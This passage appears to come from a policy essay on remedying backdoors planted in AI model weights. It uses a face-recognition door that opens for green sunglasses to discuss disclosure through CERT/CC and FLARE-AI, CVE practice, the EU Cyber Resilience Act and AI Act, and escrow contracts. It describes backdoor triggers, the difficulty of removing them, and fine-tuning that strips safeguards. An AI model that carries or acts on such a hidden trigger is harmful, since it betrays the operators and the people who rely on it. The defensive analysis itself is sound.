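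The claim is true for a fault in the weights if the operator cannot change or replace the weights and the task has no structure that allows the answers to be corrected from outside. That operator cannot stop the model from responding to the trigger, but they may still be able to make the response harmless, as the company does when it deletes Dana's face from the database. If the trigger is unknown, they cannot confirm that their precautions are enough.

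Some models can be fixed without their source code. Kim and colleagues removed backdoors from language models using the weights and the trigger, without the original training code or data.

The maker of a model may easily fix a fault that its operator cannot. No one can fix the fault only when no one can install a changed model, as with a door that accepts only signed updates and whose signing key is lost. Even with write access to every weight, an engineer who doesn't know the trigger may try a repair that leaves part of the backdoor behind, and may have to retrain from scratch to be sure of removing it.

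## Who has to supply the fix

Suppose the company has confirmed that wearing green sunglasses opens its office door, and that only the maker can install a corrected model. The company can post a guard there in the meantime. Whether the maker ever fixes the model depends on how it learns of the fault and what the law and the contract require it to do.

### Reporting a fault that has no faulty line

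Someone who finds a security flaw in a product usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. If a flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact them all. The practice suits flaws like those in the ZKTeco terminal, where a researcher can send the QR code that causes the failure and a programmer can find the database query that mishandles it.

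There is no query to find in the green sunglasses case, so the maker has to change the weights and then check that the change has not harmed anything else. The maker may also fail to reproduce the fault. The sticky note that Le Roux and colleagues tested worked only about 20% of the time when the photographs came from different days. At that rate, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five attempts would all fail, and the maker would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

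Weaker effects take far more work to confirm. CrowdStrike's prompts about Tibet led to about 8 more vulnerable answers per 100. DeepSeek would need about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A useful report therefore gives the trigger, the original inputs, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model.

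One model may also be in many products. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC's parent institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report a flaw usually don't check whether other vendors have it too. That check is laborious for a fault in the weights, because a vendor's fine-tuning may keep, weaken or remove the trigger. Each product therefore needs its own test and perhaps its own repair.

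*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most identified the model only by name, although developers told the researchers they also need to know the version and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a reporter who wants to warn them all has to fill in a different form for each company.

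Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI in response. It sends one report to as many developers, coordinators and databases as the reporter chooses, and the reporter has to answer only six questions. They have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. They also leave to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which is how a backdoor would reach many products.

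The maker may also reply that the behaviour is not a fault. For example, DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong were probably intended. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to decide such disputes.

### Model faults in vulnerability databases

In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that sets a network's weights. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the input can make such a classifier give a wrong answer. The note's examples included glasses frames that fool face recognition and road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

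CERT/CC's notes normally list the affected vendors, but this one listed none. CERT/CC had notified nobody, because it considered the flaw a property of the algorithm and not of any product. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended protecting the system around the model and training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The note was a sound general warning, but it gave no particular company anything to fix. A backdoor in one checkpoint would be a better subject for such a note, because the note could name a specific file and someone could replace it.

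Spring and Householder, who helped write the note, then explored in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. CVE is the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier, which companies use to check whether their products are affected. It was designed for flaws like ZKTeco's. Spring and Householder considered numbers for both learning algorithms and individual trained models.

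Companies that assign CVE numbers have since mostly declined to assign them for model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar behaviour from its CVE policy and directs reports about them to other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. OpenAI doesn't mention planted backdoors in the policy, but one in a hosted model would probably get no number simply because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

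NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE number to an individual model is usually wrong, because the vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the weights. The CVE Board's working group on AI took a similar view, according to the Board's minutes, and found that most issues arise in applications. This may well be true of most reports, but it doesn't fit a Lazarus edit well, because such an edit changes only the weights.

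A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, sorts flaws by type. The April 2026 version of MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries, covering adversarial inputs, unchecked output from generative models, prompt injection and unsafe settings. None is specifically for a planted backdoor. But MITRE says its entries mostly describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. By that reasoning, a backdoor could have its own entry.

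CERT/CC may fill part of the gap. McIlvenny says it can issue CVE numbers and notes for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, so a model flaw could receive a number even if the model's maker would not have assigned one. A number would help other customers learn about the green-sunglasses flaw, but it would not oblige anyone to fix it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does impose such a duty. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU and applies to the company that markets a product under its own name, even if another company built it. The buyer of a rebranded door terminal can therefore hold the company named on the box responsible.

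The duty to report took effect first, on 11 September 2026. If the door's maker learns from reliable evidence that an intruder has used the sunglasses, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning this. Both go through one online platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

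A final report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. Deleting Dana's face from the database might count as mitigation, in which case the report could be due while the trigger is still in the model's weights.

Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people will probably use the product, and it can be shorter than five years only if the expected use is shorter too. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy the product. The Act does not set a specific number of days for repairs.

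If another firm supplied the face model, the door's maker has to report the fault to that firm and also deal with it in its own product. If the maker has the model's weights and knows the trigger, it could deal with the fault even without the training photographs.

Older products are the main gap. Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties cover products already on the market, but the duty to repair covers them only if they are substantially modified after 11 December 2027. If the company bought its door in 2025, the maker has to report the intruder to the authorities, but the Act does not require it to remove the backdoor.

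Biometric access readers and smart door locks are on the Act's list of important products, which face a stricter assessment before sale. A maker that doesn't fully follow recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme needs an outside body to examine the product or the maker's quality system. A product examination covers technical documents and sample units. The list of required documents includes the system's architecture and software components, but weights and training data are not on it. The examination could therefore be little more than black-box testing, which is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger.

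A maker that is closing down has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. This rule doesn't require it to hand over the model or the signing key.

### Whether a fault in the weights is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition covers the whole product, not just its code, and applies whether or not anyone planted the flaw. A door that opens for anyone in green sunglasses therefore has a vulnerability. A door that opens for strangers in low winter sun probably has one too, because an intruder who learns about it can wait for a clear morning.

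For reporting purposes, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. A courier walking in by accident on a sunny morning would not count, but the maker might still have to report the event as a severe incident if it shows that the door can no longer protect an important function.

The argument is weaker for a model on its own. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers, so someone could argue that a downloaded checkpoint is not a software product. Even if it is, non-commercial publishers of free and open-source software are largely exempt. Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends on what the model does. If the door relies on a server to recognise faces, the Act covers that server if the door's maker designed or commissioned its software. The Act does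 not cover an ordinary website that offers a chatbot.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) points out. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) noted that separate guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act might come later. The reading given here is the natural one, but no court has confirmed it.

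Even on this reading, the Act has limits. It bans selling a product with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, so a maker who doesn't know about a backdoor can sell the door without breaking this rule. Once someone finds the fault, the maker has to "address and remediate" it, but another clause uses the phrase "fixed or mitigated", so a maker could claim that a filter against green sunglasses is enough. A regulator would have good reason to disagree, since similar glasses might still open the door.

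### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. An edge-case failure, such as the one in winter sun, fits better under the accuracy and robustness requirements.

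The European Union treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) gives the new dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on these systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly bought time.

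| Duties | Start date | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | All products in its scope, including those already sold |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security and repair | 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market from that date, and older ones after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, Article 15: listed uses | 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems defined by their use, such as hiring |
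| AI Act, Article 15: regulated products | August 2028 | High-risk AI in products subject to certain other EU safety laws |

Article 15 may not apply to the office door at all. The AI Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use, but its preamble excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity to let them into a building. The exclusion might not apply if the same cameras also tracked employees around the office, or if their employer used the records to judge their performance. For a door system used only for entry, the Cyber Resilience Act is the more important law.

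### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires makers of connected devices to supply security updates for a minimum period. California requires "reasonable" security features in such devices, and a 2020 federal law sets standards for devices that federal agencies buy. Neither law gives a private company a clear right to a repaired face model.

Vehicle makers, however, must fix safety defects free of charge. A backdoor that made a car misread stop signs could therefore lead to a compulsory recall, even though the fault is in the model's weights.

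Carnegie Mellon University reports that recent federal initiatives call for better coordination on AI vulnerabilities, including a national clearinghouse. More companies could learn about a fault through a clearinghouse, but they would still need another way to force the maker to fix it. An American office with a faulty door would usually have to rely on its contract.

### What a buyer can secure by contract

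European buyers also need a good contract, especially for products sold before December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act lets any buyer demand more than the legal minimum. It also lets a maker and a business customer agree that updates for a tailor-made product will not be free, so a company that orders a custom door system should check its contract for such a clause.

The contract should first define what counts as a defect. If the maker promises only to correct "software errors", the two sides may dispute whether weights are software. The contract could instead require a fix whenever any clothing, object or lighting lets strangers in much more often than the advertised false-match rate, whatever the cause. It could set a deadline of perhaps a few days for containing the defect and a later one for removing it. The maker should have to show that the repair works in a test both sides agreed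 on in advance.

A right to test matters because the owner of a sealed door can see little of how it works. At a minimum, the company could ask for permission to test the door with accessories and printed images, and for access to the match scores, which some filters need. A stronger clause would let an independent specialist examine the weights on the maker's premises under a confidentiality agreement, similar to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe.

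To prepare for the maker's failure, the company can require a deposit with a third party, an arrangement known as escrow. The third party releases the material if the maker goes out of business, ends support or misses the deadline for a repair. Software customers have long done this with source code. For the door, source code alone would be of little use, and the deposit would need several other things:

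- the weights of every model in the system, updated with each release
- the code that runs and trains them
- the training data, or records good enough to find and replace it
- a way to install a repaired model

The training data matters mainly if nobody knows the trigger and an engineer has to train a new model from scratch. But the photographs in it may show people who never agreed to their transfer. If the maker bought the model from a supplier, it may not have the photographs, and the supplier would then have to join the agreement.

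Installation is the easiest part to overlook. If every door of that type accepts the same signing key, any customer given the key could install software on everyone else's doors. A safer design lets each owner add a key that works only on their own unit. The third party should also load the deposited weights and compare their hash with that of the model in the installed door, since an incomplete or outdated deposit might otherwise go unnoticed until the maker had gone.

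If no repair is possible, the company will want a replacement or a refund. Another unit from the same product line would probably contain the same weights, so the replacement needs a separately trained face model. The maker should also pay for re-enrolling every employee. A large airport might get all these terms, but a small office buying one door will probably have to accept the standard contract. The office may do better to choose a unit whose latch also works with another company's reader.

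### Why makers withhold the weights

Makers have good reasons not to give customers the weights. CERT/CC warns that more access to a model generally makes it easier to fool. Someone with the weights of the door's model can prepare an adversarial spectacle frame without making hundreds of attempts in front of a camera. If 5,000 doors use the same model, one leaked copy would help attackers prepare for all of them.

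The weights are also what a competitor would most like to copy, and a maker can't recall them once they have spread. The weights may reveal something about the people in the training photographs. A maker could also be blamed for an accident after a customer modified the model badly. With language models, a customer could use fine-tuning to remove safeguards against harmful requests.

These reasons are weaker once a serious fault is known and the maker won't repair it. Secrecy doesn't stop an intruder who already owns the sunglasses, and a determined attacker may be able to copy the weights from a device's memory. The reasons also apply mainly to giving every customer the weights. A supervised examination reveals much less, and a deposit with a third party reveals nothing to the customer unless the maker fails to meet its obligations. The deposit does create another copy that someone could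 steal, so the third party has to protect it as carefully as the maker does.
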